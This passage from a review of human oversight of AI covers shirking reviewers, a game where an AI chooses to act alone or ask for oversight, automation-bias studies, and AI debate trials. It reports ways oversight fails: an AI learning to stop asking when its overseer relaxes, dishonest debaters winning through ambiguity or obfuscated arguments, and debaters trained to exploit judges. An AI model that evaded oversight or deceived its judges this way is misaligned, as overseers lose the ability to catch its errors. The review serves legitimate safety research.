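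In AI oversight, the closest match to this pair is a principal and a reviewer, and the reviewer shirks by accepting answers without reading them. The results suggest that a principal might do well to thank and reward good reviewers instead of relying on inspections and penalties. But employers in the experiment could tell from each round's earnings whether the employee had worked, even if they hadn't inspected. This let them be generous without being fooled, and in the two reward groups they rewarded shirkers in only 48 of 480 cases. A principal sees only verdicts, so if it stops auditing because the relationship is going well, it will reward reviewers who read nothing as much as the others.

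An auditor's goodwill toward an AI is even riskier. It may lead her to inspect the AI less often, but any rewards she gives, like penalties, affect the AI only if the developer uses them in training.

### A game in which the AI asks for oversight

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model oversight as a problem of cooperation. An AI with fixed behaviour proposes an action at each step. A separate control layer decides whether the AI will *play* (act on its own) or *ask*, while the human simultaneously decides whether to *trust* or *oversee*. The proposed action goes ahead unless the AI asks and the human oversees, in which case she can replace the action or shut the system down. She can't stop an AI that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on whether the AI asks.

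Their main result assumes that the two players' incentives share a common *potential*. This is a single function, Φ, that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own expected payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Each player's payoff is then the potential plus a term that depends only on what the other player does:

AI's payoff = Φ(both strategies) + *U*_AI(human's strategy)

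Human's payoff = Φ(both strategies) + *U*_H(AI's strategy)

They also assume that the human's extra term, *U*_H, never falls when the AI switches from asking to playing, so she gets no separate benefit from being asked. Suppose the AI gains by making this switch in some situation. The human's strategy hasn't changed, so *U*_AI hasn't either, and the gain must come from a rise in Φ. The human gets the same rise and *U*_H hasn't fallen, so under these assumptions, an AI that gains from more autonomy doesn't harm its overseer by taking it.

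The simplest way to satisfy the assumptions is to give both players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if the players can avoid unsafe actions at all, some pair of strategies avoids them with the least possible oversight, and neither player can save effort by changing strategy without giving up safety.

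The researchers first tested the idea on a grid that an AI had learned to cross before they put lava in its path. Violations fell from about 15% to zero during training, and by the end the AI asked and the simulated human oversaw about 28% of the time. The second test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant acts on an unclear request, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

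However, a language model played the human. Both players were copies of the same 30-billion-parameter model, and the researchers trained both on the shared reward. The experiment shows that two such models can learn to coordinate, but not that a person would. Overman and Bayati leave tests of real overseers to future work.

### An overseer who trusts too readily

The theorem compares playing with asking while the human's behaviour stays fixed, so it is much less reassuring if she rarely oversees. As an example, the table shows the payoff that both players receive when a proposal is certain to be unsafe, using the penalties from the grid experiment (50 for a violation, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing).

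| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The game has an equilibrium in which the AI asks and the human oversees, and another in which the AI plays and the human trusts. If the human always trusts, the unsafe action goes ahead whether or not the AI asks, so asking only adds a penalty of 0.1. The AI therefore does better to play, and the human is no worse off than if the AI had asked. This outcome is consistent with the theorem, even though the unsafe action still causes harm.

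With a penalty this large, the bad equilibrium is fragile, because the AI does better to ask if there is more than a 0.2% chance that the human will oversee. But if the proposal has only a 1% chance of causing a violation, the expected loss is 0.5, and asking is worthwhile only if the human oversees more than 20% of the time. Overseeing is likewise worthwhile for the human only if she expects the AI to ask more than 20% of the time. A well-meaning AI can therefore learn to stop asking if its overseer relaxes after a long run of safe actions.

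A person's incentives are also unlikely to match the AI's exactly, because a designer can program the shared reward into a model but not into a person. Suppose an overseer on a wage bears only a thousandth of the loss from a violation, or 0.05, and counts the effort of overseeing as a loss of 0.1. The effort outweighs her share of the loss, so she will never oversee, even when the AI asks about something that is certain to go wrong.

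Overman and Bayati have a version of the theorem for incentives that match only approximately. If each player's reward at each step consists of a common part plus a private part of at most κ, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI gains by switching from asking to playing. Here γ is the weight on the next step's rewards relative to the current step's. In the grid experiment γ was 0.99, so a private part of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40, close to the loss from a whole violation. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out serious harm.

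### When the AI knows something the overseer doesn't

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends the game to a setting where only the AI knows how good its proposal is and only the human knows what she values.

In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall. The operator can't see this. She thinks there is a 30% chance that such a proposal is hazardous, which would be worth −840 to her on average, and a 70% chance that it is safe, which would be worth +430. Her expected payoff from trusting the robot is:

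0.70 · 430 − 0.30 · 840 = +49

If she relies only on this calculation, she lets the robot go ahead even if it asks. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects this doesn't ask. The stack then falls, even though both players want the same thing and the robot knows about the danger.

The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the proposal is worth −840, and she stops it. Even if the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she would want to stop a hazardous retrieval, asking in hazardous cases raises the average payoff by 0.30 · (0.5 · 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal.

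This works only if requests are rare enough to be informative. The operator stops a proposal when she thinks the chance of a hazard is above about 34%. If 5% of proposals are hazardous and the robot asks about all of those, it can also ask about roughly 10% of the safe ones. If it asks about more, her estimate after a request falls below 34% and she no longer stops the proposal. If a cautious robot asks about every proposal, she learns nothing from a request and has no reason to stop any of them.

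Experience can also correct an overseer who trusts too much. In Tong's example, a hazardous retrieval drops something nine times out of ten and a safe one never does, so the operator will probably learn after one accident. One accident is tolerable if nobody is standing in the warehouse aisle. Alternatively, the robot can make a request it expects her to ignore, so that she takes the next one seriously. These results are all theoretical, and we don't yet know whether people interpret an AI's requests as Tong's operator should.

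### Blame for following the AI and for overruling it

Blame changes the earlier rule for when a reviewer accepts an AI's answer. Suppose she earns $10 for a right decision and expects a mistake to cost her the equivalent of $90 in lost reputation or legal liability. She is right 95% of the time when she works out the answer herself, which takes effort worth $1. If a mistake costs her the same whether the answer was hers or the AI's, she accepts the AI's answer when it is at least 94% likely to be right.

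Now suppose her employer is more forgiving of mistakes she makes by following the AI, so that one costs her only $40. Her threshold falls to 88%. If her employer is instead harsher on people who "let the computer decide", and such a mistake costs her $140, her threshold rises to 96%. Liability can therefore make her rely on the AI more or less, depending on which mistake is easier to defend. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer system can also weaken its users' sense of moral responsibility and thereby erode accountability.

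### Whether accountability makes people check

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how people behave with an automated aid when nobody holds them specially accountable. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they tracked a target and responded to gauges and points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

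When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 events out of six, compared with 0.18 for students who never had one. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in 3.92 cases out of six. Overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain this, because students estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, and it was actually right 94% of the time. Overall, students responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100 with the aid and 84 without it.

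Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether holding people accountable reduces automation bias. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less of it. The researchers attributed missed events to lapses of vigilance, and wrongly followed recommendations partly to people not taking in contrary information and partly to a belief that the automated aid's judgment was better. Accountability might help with the first two problems by making people look, but it is less clear why it would help someone who has seen the contrary information and still believes the aid.

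A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable for their performance.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect, but those who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also report less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. These comparisons can't show that feeling accountable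 caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

Students and pilots may have responded differently because pilots were already used to being held accountable. A student in a laboratory normally answers to nobody for missing a gauge, so having to justify her performance is new to her, while a pilot already answers for every flight, so a researcher's extra demand may add little. If so, accountability should help most with overseers who currently have none, such as anonymous raters, and least with doctors or lawyers who already answer to a professional body. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

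### Mistakes that other people see

People can be held accountable only for mistakes that come to light. Tennis offers a good test because, from the mid-2000s, players at top tournaments could appeal calls to Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball and could publicly overrule officials. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, compared umpires' calls before and after this change.

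Tennis umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system, could overrule them. They also called more balls in, which meant they wrongly called fewer balls out and more balls in. Researchers fitted a model in which umpires choose how much attention to pay and dislike being overruled, and estimated that umpires came to care twice as much as before about wrongly calling a ball out.

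A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and the players can't resume it when the machine shows that the ball was in. An umpire who minds both mistakes equally calls a ball out when she is at least 50% sure. If a wrong "out" call becomes twice as bad as a wrong "in" call, she calls a ball out only when she is at least 67% sure. She then calls a ball in when she thinks it is 60% likely to be out, even though her eyesight hasn't changed.

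In tennis, a machine reviews people's decisions, whereas in most AI oversight people review a machine's, so the tennis result applies most directly to protocols in which a person or another AI reviews the reviewers. A reviewer can avoid embarrassment by rejecting fewer answers if the second review covers only rejections, or by rejecting more if it covers only approvals. Either way, the principal may see fewer mistakes in the cases it examines while mistakes accumulate in the others.

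In bail decisions, an algorithm's advice seems to protect judges from blame. A judge who releases a defendant before trial may face public anger if the defendant commits a violent crime, but nobody can prove she made a mistake if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by about 40%.

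Albright separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the algorithm's prediction, and argues that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame if a release went wrong. Suppose a judge considers a release that ends in violence nine times as bad as an unnecessary detention. She releases defendants whose risk is below 10%. If a lenient recommendation halves the blame she expects, she releases those whose risk is below about 18%, even if the recommendation gives her no new information about them. The pattern fits this explanation, but it could also arise if judges took the recommendation as advice from someone who had thought more about the matter.

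This was an improvement only if judges were too strict before. In safety review, the same protection from blame could be dangerous. Like a judge, a safety reviewer risks blame mainly for what she lets through, so fear of blame alone should make her block too much. If a second AI has marked the action "safe", she can point to that mark, and she may lose her caution just when both AIs have made the same mistake.

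### Answering for the outcome or for the procedure

An overseer can be accountable for whether her decision turned out right (*outcome accountability*) or for how she reached it (*procedural accountability*). Outcome accountability lets her choose her own method but exposes her to luck. Procedural accountability protects her from bad luck, though she may follow the required steps without thinking. In the dissertation *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga asks which of the two produces more accurate judgments.

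Studies disagree on whether people judge better when they are held accountable for their process or for their outcomes. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that accountability for process improved people's judgments, partly because they used more of the available information, while accountability for outcomes had only harmful effects. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time, but the process group was better at sharing useful knowledge.

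Feedback may explain much of the difference. Forecasters held accountable for outcomes over ten months could see how their predictions turned out and adjust their methods. In a short experiment, the same accountability may produce little except anxiety. Most overseers of AI get little feedback, so their situation is closer to the short experiment.

Rare errors weaken outcome accountability further. If an AI is wrong once in a hundred answers and the principal eventually discovers a tenth of the mistakes, a reviewer who reads nothing will have to answer for one decision in a thousand. She may reasonably expect to have changed jobs before the principal discovers a mistake. Planted errors would give the principal more outcomes to judge her by. In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students had to answer for their accuracy on a task where the researchers knew every correct response. Most principals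 are much less able to judge reviewers by outcomes.

Procedural accountability doesn't require the principal to know the right answer, but its effect depends on the procedure. If the rule is to consult the AI and record its recommendation, a reviewer who agrees with everything has followed the rule perfectly and has a defence much like the cover Albright describes. If she has to write down which evidence she checked and what would have changed her mind, she can still invent the entries, but doing so convincingly takes some of the effort she was trying to avoid.

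## How human judges and debaters behave in AI debate

An overseer who can't evaluate an AI's answer herself may still be able to tell which of two AIs has the better argument. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Proponents hope that honest arguments will usually win, so that models trained this way learn to be honest. In several trials, people judged more accurately after a debate than after listening to a single AI adviser. But dishonest debaters have found ways to win, and almost nobody has tested whether paying judges for accuracy makes them more accurate.

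### Debate as a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.

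"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. But if both debaters always raise their best objection and one of them runs out, she can infer that the objections nobody raised were weaker.

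Debate can also check very long calculations. Suppose a debater states the result of a calculation with a million steps. It also has to state the halfway result, and its opponent says which half contains a mistake. They then split that half again, and so on. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters with a suitable judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge in their proof is an algorithm, and they present the result only as an analogy for debates with human judges.

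The argument for honesty rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Let *w* be the probability that the judge picks an honest debater over a lying one, and suppose that two honest debaters, or two liars, each win half the time. A debater's chance of winning is then:

| | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Debater is honest | 50% | *w* |
| Debater lies | 1 − *w* | 50% |

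If *w*, an honest debater's chance of beating a lying one, is above 50%, honesty is the better strategy whatever the opponent does, and the only equilibrium is for both to be honest. If *w* is below 50%, both lie. The judge can therefore make many mistakes, but she has to be right more often than not on every kind of question, because debaters could learn to be honest about some subjects and lie about others. Irving and colleagues say that whether lying is harder has to be tested in each setting, and they hope for honest equilibria where it is.

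### What the claim asks of the judge

For honest debaters to win, the judge has to do several things:

- She has to judge the final statement correctly, once neither debater has anything useful to add.
- She has to keep an open mind until then. In the holiday example, she might feel sure of Bali after the second statement and of Alaska after the third.
- She has to penalise a debater who abandons its answer when challenged, even if its new answer is better. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.
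- She has to decide on the basis of the arguments, even if they contradict what she believed before.

The judge in an AI debate has to read the debate, but the theory includes no incentive for her to do so, because only the debaters are players in the game and the judge has no payoff.

A bonus for correct verdicts could give a judge a reason to read the debate, and it might avoid incentive collapse. Reading stays just as useful to her when the AI improves, because one of the two debaters is still defending a wrong answer. But this only works if she doesn't know which answer the AI would have given by itself. If she knows it and the AI is right 99% of the time, she does better to pick that answer without reading anything. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that judges may well see the AI's own answer or have a good idea of what it is.

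### How dishonest debaters won

The first serious problems with debate appeared in trials at OpenAI in which people played the debaters. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes the team's work in late 2019 on getting correct answers from experts when the evaluators aren't experts. The questions were mostly simple but counterintuitive physics problems, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The trials were small and were designed to find the limits of debate rather than to measure average accuracy. AISI reports that the trials showed malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making arguments whose flaws are hard to find.

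As an example of ambiguity, suppose a dishonest debater says there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It claims that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the first claim, and 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the second. Each list looks fine on its own, but the debater has counted 5 twice by changing what "between" means. An opponent could easily point this out here, but an ordinary argument has too many possible ambiguities to clear them all up in advance.

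The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made its claim, and quote the reply to the judge. The honest debater could ask the copy whether "between" includes the endpoints. The copy doesn't know which claim the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it says yes, 5 belongs to both ranges and the total is wrong. If it says no, the two smaller counts are wrong.

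Cross-examination is easy with AI debaters, because a developer can save a copy of a model at any point in the debate for later questioning. AISI notes that researchers can't fully reproduce this with human debaters, because a person can't be returned to an earlier state of mind. More recent human trials haven't used cross-examination, according to AISI, which lists replicating its benefits as an open problem.

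Cross-examination doesn't solve the second problem, which *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, calls *obfuscated arguments*. The dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find. If one of 100 steps is wrong and the honest debater has to guess which one to challenge, it picks a sound step 99 times out of 100, and its opponent can successfully defend that step. The honest debater could instead tell the judge there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a valid argument. Even a careful, well-paid judge can't tell from this exchange whether the argument is flawed.

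Theorists have since tried to reduce what honest debaters must be able to do. The original game assumes that an honest debater can simulate an AI for exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many, even if its dishonest opponent uses exponentially many. In 2025, the same three researchers proposed *prover–estimator debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments. One model breaks the question into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the exact mistake.

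The newer protocol assumes that small changes in these probabilities don't greatly change the answer. This can fail for a long chain of reasoning. If each of 100 independent steps is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument is 90% likely to be right, but if each is 99% likely, the whole argument is only 37% likely. AISI says nobody has tested the protocol empirically and suggests trying it with human participants. Carro, Mester and colleagues still listed it with the theoretical work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), so there seem to be no human results yet.

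### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The next group of trials used questions about short stories. The debaters could read the full story, while the judge had little or no access to it, so the debaters knew more than the judge without having to be superhuman AIs. These trials usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is assigned the wrong one half the time.

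In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates with one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues also used human debaters, but found that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) relays three possible explanations for the different results. Judges in Michael's study could decide when the debate ended, they could ask questions, and they couldn't read any of the story being debated, whereas Parrish's judges could read it for a short time.

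Advisers in these trials seem to have an advantage because nobody exposes what they leave out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when Michael and colleagues used human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who knows the story can quote the missing passage.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and advisers. Debate again helped human judges, who became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate as the adviser got stronger, because they agreed with it more often even though it was still wrong half the time. This is probably the most encouraging result for debate, since it suggests that competition can make a model's persuasiveness help the judge. But part of the benefit may come from learning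 what is in the story, which wouldn't help a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

These trials provide little evidence about incentives because they compared ways of presenting arguments, not ways of paying judges. Recchia and colleagues mention that Parrish's team tied pay to the quality of people's answers, but say the effect of doing so remains understudied in this field.

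### Judges who already have an opinion

Two later trials tested whether debate helps people who start out with the wrong view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. The judges could question the AI over three rounds in both conditions. Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. They first asked people about a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed, and then about a more specific statement that the AIs would argue over. Each person judged only one debate or consultation.

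| Judges' accuracy, before → after | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Correct general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Wrong general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

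Debate looks better than consultation in both trials, though neither comparison fully isolates the effect of debate. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultations first, with 68 people, and then chose 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore also had more practice. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, but people who engage thoughtfully might learn more from any discussion.

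Carro and colleagues' trial was smaller, with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. After debate, 19 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong. After hearing from the adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was 57.6%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so its true accuracy could be no better than a coin toss. The nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

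Debaters' incentives depend more on judges' final accuracy than on how much it improved. Judges with the wrong general belief became much more accurate, but still picked the false statement 56% of the time. A debater trained only on judges like these would learn to argue for the false statement, so debate can correct many people and still reward dishonesty. This group had 45 people, so the true error rate could be on either side of 50%.

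The single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' trial, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after a consultation and from 58% to 68% after a debate. People also depended heavily on their adviser. In Rahman and colleagues' results, combined across different starting opinions, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it didn't.

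Neither trial varied pay to test its effect. Carro and colleagues adjusted pay both to reflect how long the tasks turned out to take and to get people to group sessions on time. As a result, the groups also differed in pay, with debate judges earning an average of £16.93 an hour and judges with a single adviser earning £11.48.

### A bonus for questioning the AI well

Recchia and colleagues varied what people knew about a bonus. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, and each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial answer, questioned the language model GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the model was usually right, but not always. When the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four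 correctly.

The experiment had a 2×2 design. Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to the model, which is roughly a one-turn debate. Independently of this, half learned they could earn a £6 bonus on top of their £18.16 fee.

Participants' accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.71 after they talked to the model, but they would have scored 0.75 by copying its original answers. Those who saw both arguments scored 0.73 and the others 0.69, a difference that wasn't significant in the planned analysis. In an exploratory comparison, seeing both arguments helped people when the model's original answer was wrong and made them less inclined to move toward that answer, as one would want from an overseer.

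Knowing about the £6 bonus had no significant effect on participants' accuracy, their confidence in the correct answer or how far they followed the model. But this is a weak test of incentives, because the bonus didn't depend on whether participants answered correctly. The researchers gave an AI one of a participant's conversations, told it to imitate the participant's way of questioning, and tested it on 72 similar questions. The participant earned the bonus only if this raised the AI's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. Nobody earned it, although one person's conversations raised the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Participants had little way of knowing what would help an AI imitator, so they could reasonably ignore the bonus and just try to answer the questions.

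A second study offered much more money for something people could control. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also got its suggestions for what to look up, but these didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. The first 67 people earned $17.50 per question, plus $100 if they explained their reasoning. The other 39 could also earn an extra $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the 48 questions.

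At 74% accuracy, the bonus comes to about $500 per person. Yet people without the suggestions scored 0.74 in both waves. The researchers didn't assign people to waves at random and also changed the instructions between waves, so this isn't a proper test of the bonus either, but it does suggest that money wasn't the main obstacle. Someone who raised her accuracy by five percentage points would have earned only about $34 more over some 16 hours of research, and many people may not have known how to improve even that much.

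### When a judge adds anything

Recchia and colleagues' participants did worse than the model, while judges in the consultancy trials often did better than their adviser. This partly reflects how often the AI was right. If it is right with probability *q*, and the judge is right with probability *a* when the AI is right and *b* when it is wrong, her overall accuracy is:

*q* · *a* + (1 − *q*) · *b*

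A judge beats the AI only if the AI's accuracy, *q*, is less than *b*/(*b* + 1 − *a*), where *a* is the judge's accuracy when the AI is right and *b* is her accuracy when it is wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, judges answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, so *b* was 37.5%. Given the overall accuracy of 71%, *a* must have been about 82%. At these rates, a judge improves on the AI only if the AI is right less than about 68% of the time. The rates were similar in the COVID-19 trial, at 37% and 84%, but the adviser there was right only about half the time.

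A judge can look useful in a trial where the adviser is wrong half the time and still make a more accurate AI's answers worse. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a judge catches 37.5% of its errors, the judge can reject at most about 2% of its correct answers before doing more harm than good. Debate might help judges catch more errors and reject fewer correct answers, but trials that only compare it with a deliberately unreliable adviser can't show whether it helps enough to improve on an accurate AI's answers.

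### Judges who can't and judges who don't try

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A bonus can't fix a check that can't expose the error, as with an obfuscated argument. As with the crowdwork tasks described earlier, it can reduce mistakes in carrying out the check only where trying harder helps.

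Most of the failures in these trials look more like problems of ability than of motivation. The researchers also removed many people who might have lacked motivation. Carro and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Recchia and colleagues replaced participants in their first study who averaged less than two minutes per question, and for the second they chose freelancers who had already done a smaller version of the task carefully. This screening makes it easier to see what a willing judge can do. Raters who judge debates all day for a flat wage might do considerably worse, and they are the people a bonus would be most likely to help.

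A trial could test whether judges choose the wrong side because they read carelessly or because they can't tell which argument is right. It would randomly offer some judges a bonus for correct verdicts and ask all of them what each debater's main argument was. If the bonus improves both recall and verdicts, some judges weren't reading closely enough. If judges remember the arguments but still choose the wrong side, they probably need a better debate or more knowledge of the subject.

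Pooling judges' verdicts may help when individual judges make different mistakes, but voting can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Carro and colleagues combined their participants' verdicts into groups of three after the fact. Majority voting raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people instead discussed the debate together, the discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

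Mistakes that judges share are especially dangerous because debaters can learn to exploit them, which researchers call *judge hacking*. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. The debaters in their own study argued for assigned statements and were not trained against their human judges. Judges in such a study could therefore be more accurate than they would be against a model trained on thousands of verdicts from similar judges.

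## Designing protocols around observed behaviour

A pay rule that works in theory can fail because people choose carelessly, misjudge the odds or don't understand what the rule rewards. A principal can allow for this by making the right choice better for people by a comfortable margin, by measuring how they respond and designing the protocol around the results, or by simplifying the rule until they can see which choice is best for them.

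### Leaving a margin

Take the reviewer whose checks cost her 20 cents and whose AI is wrong one time in ten. A bonus of $2.20 per correct decision makes checking worth 2 cents more than accepting, so a perfect optimiser always checks. Under the logit quantal response formula, the outcome depends on λ, the precision of her choices. With λ at 20 per dollar, she checks only 60% of the time. For her to check with probability *P*, checking has to be better by:

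margin = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*))/λ

For 95%, the margin is 14.7 cents, which requires a bonus of $3.47. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the same margin raises the required bonus from $20 to about $35. If 5% of items are sentinel tasks, it raises the required bonus for catching one from $4 to about $7.

The principal rarely knows λ. If λ is actually 10, a reviewer with the $3.47 bonus checks 81% of the time. The margin also allows only for random errors, not for false beliefs. If the reviewer wrongly believes that the AI errs 5% of the time, checking looks worse to her than accepting, and she checks 37% of the time even when λ is 20.

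Assuming that people are imprecise can lead a principal to overestimate compliance. In the earlier game between a solver and an auditor, doubling the solver's penalty raised compliance to 91.5%, but only because the auditor made errors (λ = 5). With a more precise auditor (λ = 20), compliance is 69%. The principal could instead ensure at least 90% compliance, however precise the auditor is, by keeping the original penalty and raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 4.7.

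A margin suits a principal who knows the payoffs fairly well but can't run a large trial. It also helps when pay or error rates change often, because the principal can use a single estimate of λ to predict how overseers will respond to each new bonus.

### Security games with human opponents

Security researchers have tested this approach on people. Software that schedules guards at airports and other sites had been designed for perfectly rational attackers. In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues computed guard schedules for attackers who make errors. Their extended study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), gives fuller results.

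Players in their online game chose one of eight gates to attack, knowing that guards protected three of them. For each gate, they saw the probability that it was guarded, the points they would win if it wasn't and the points they would lose if it was. Each point was worth one cent.

One version of the game shows the margin's effect. The schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker made every gate worth about 1 point to the attacker. The defender gained 5.8 points on average if the attacker chose gate 2, but lost 6 if he chose gate 6, which had no guard. A quantal response schedule made gate 2 worth 3.3 points to the attacker and gate 6 worth −0.8. This reduced the defender's gain against a perfect attacker to 3.2 points, but made an attacker who makes errors less likely to choose a gate where the defender loses heavily. The precaution was reasonable, since about 10% of players attacked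 gate 6 under other schedules that left it almost unguarded.

The quantal response schedules earned the defender significantly more than the perfect-rationality schedule in six of seven sets of payoffs. In all seven, they also beat a schedule designed for the worst possible attack, though that schedule generally had the best worst-case result. About 67% of players didn't attack the gate that the perfect-rationality model predicted.

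Yang and colleagues estimated λ at 0.76 per point from one group of people and 0.55 from another. With two options, the better one would have to be worth 3.9 points more for people to choose it 95% of the time under the first estimate, and 5.4 points more under the second. Yet schedules based on the two estimates performed about equally well, so the defender didn't need an exact λ to improve on the schedule that assumed perfect rationality.

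Some errors were systematic. In two further games, more than 10% of players attacked the least guarded gate, where the defender had a lot to lose. A modified model that accounted for players' attraction to that gate produced a schedule under which nobody attacked it. A principal should therefore look at which mistakes people make as well as how many.

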